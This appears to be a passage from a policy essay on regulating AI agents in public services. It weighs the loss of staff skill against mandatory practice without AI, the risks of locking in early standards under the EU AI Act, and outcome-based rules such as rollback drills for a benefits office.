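Evidence on how much practice is needed is weak. In the simulation by Park and colleagues, final skill rises 2.7-fold when the AI fails periodically, which would favour switching agents off completely from time to time. But the model has too many problems for a regulator to rely on that number. Removing agents from real offices at staggered times would give better evidence.

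Practising without AI can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found somewhat fewer polyps once they lost the AI, so a compulsory day without it might leave some patients with undetected polyps. Institutions could reduce this risk by letting the person do the whole task first and having the AI check the result before it takes effect. This would work for claims and scans, but not for work that leaves no time for a check.

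### The case against early standards

A standard can itself become locked in. Once suppliers have designed products around it, auditors have learned to check it and institutions have paid for certificates, all of them lose something if it changes. David used the term "angry orphans" for users left with a technology that lost out when a standard was set, and their losses are a reason for governments not to choose too soon. He often preferred that governments use the early window to keep several options available instead of picking one. Gans similarly argues that if only one kind of AI system has been seriously developed by the time a harm appears, regulators will have no safer alternative to steer people towards.

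The AI Act shows how quickly early rules can become outdated. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add one during the negotiations. Agents later raised the same difficulty. The EU's 2026 amendments list "Agentic AI" only as an example in a catch-all category for emerging technologies. Assessment bodies use this category to describe what they are competent to examine.

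Suppose a regulator had required in 2026 that a clerk approve every decision an agent drafts. In the benefits office, this would keep about 20 clerks busy, and suppliers would build approval screens for them. Research might then show that approving drafts does little to preserve clerks' skill at deciding claims. By that time, every certified product would include the approval screens, and the office would have organised its remaining staff around them. The office would comply fully with the safety standard but have 26 fewer clerks than it needs for a rollback.

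The people who write early standards also tend to come from the companies that will have to follow them, since few others know the technology. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for more openness about how standards bodies do this work. An established supplier may prefer a standard that fits its own product, which would make that supplier harder to replace.

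These objections apply less to rules that prescribe a result than to rules that prescribe a method. For example, a regulator could require the office to show in a yearly drill that it could still decide every claim within six months if it suddenly lost its agents. The office could meet this requirement with more clerks, older software or an agreement to borrow staff from a neighbouring region. If AI makes training faster, the office will need fewer clerks, and no one will have to rewrite the rule. The regulator can set the six-month limit now because it depends on how long a delay claimants can tolerate, not on a forecast of what agents will do.

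Such a rule still has drawbacks. Drills take staff away from other work, and an office that knows the date can prepare for it. A small institution that cannot afford both the agents and the fallback may decide against agents that would have served people well. A regulator can limit that loss by applying the rule only where a long interruption would do serious harm, such as in benefits or hospital referrals, and exempting uses like drafting an office newsletter.
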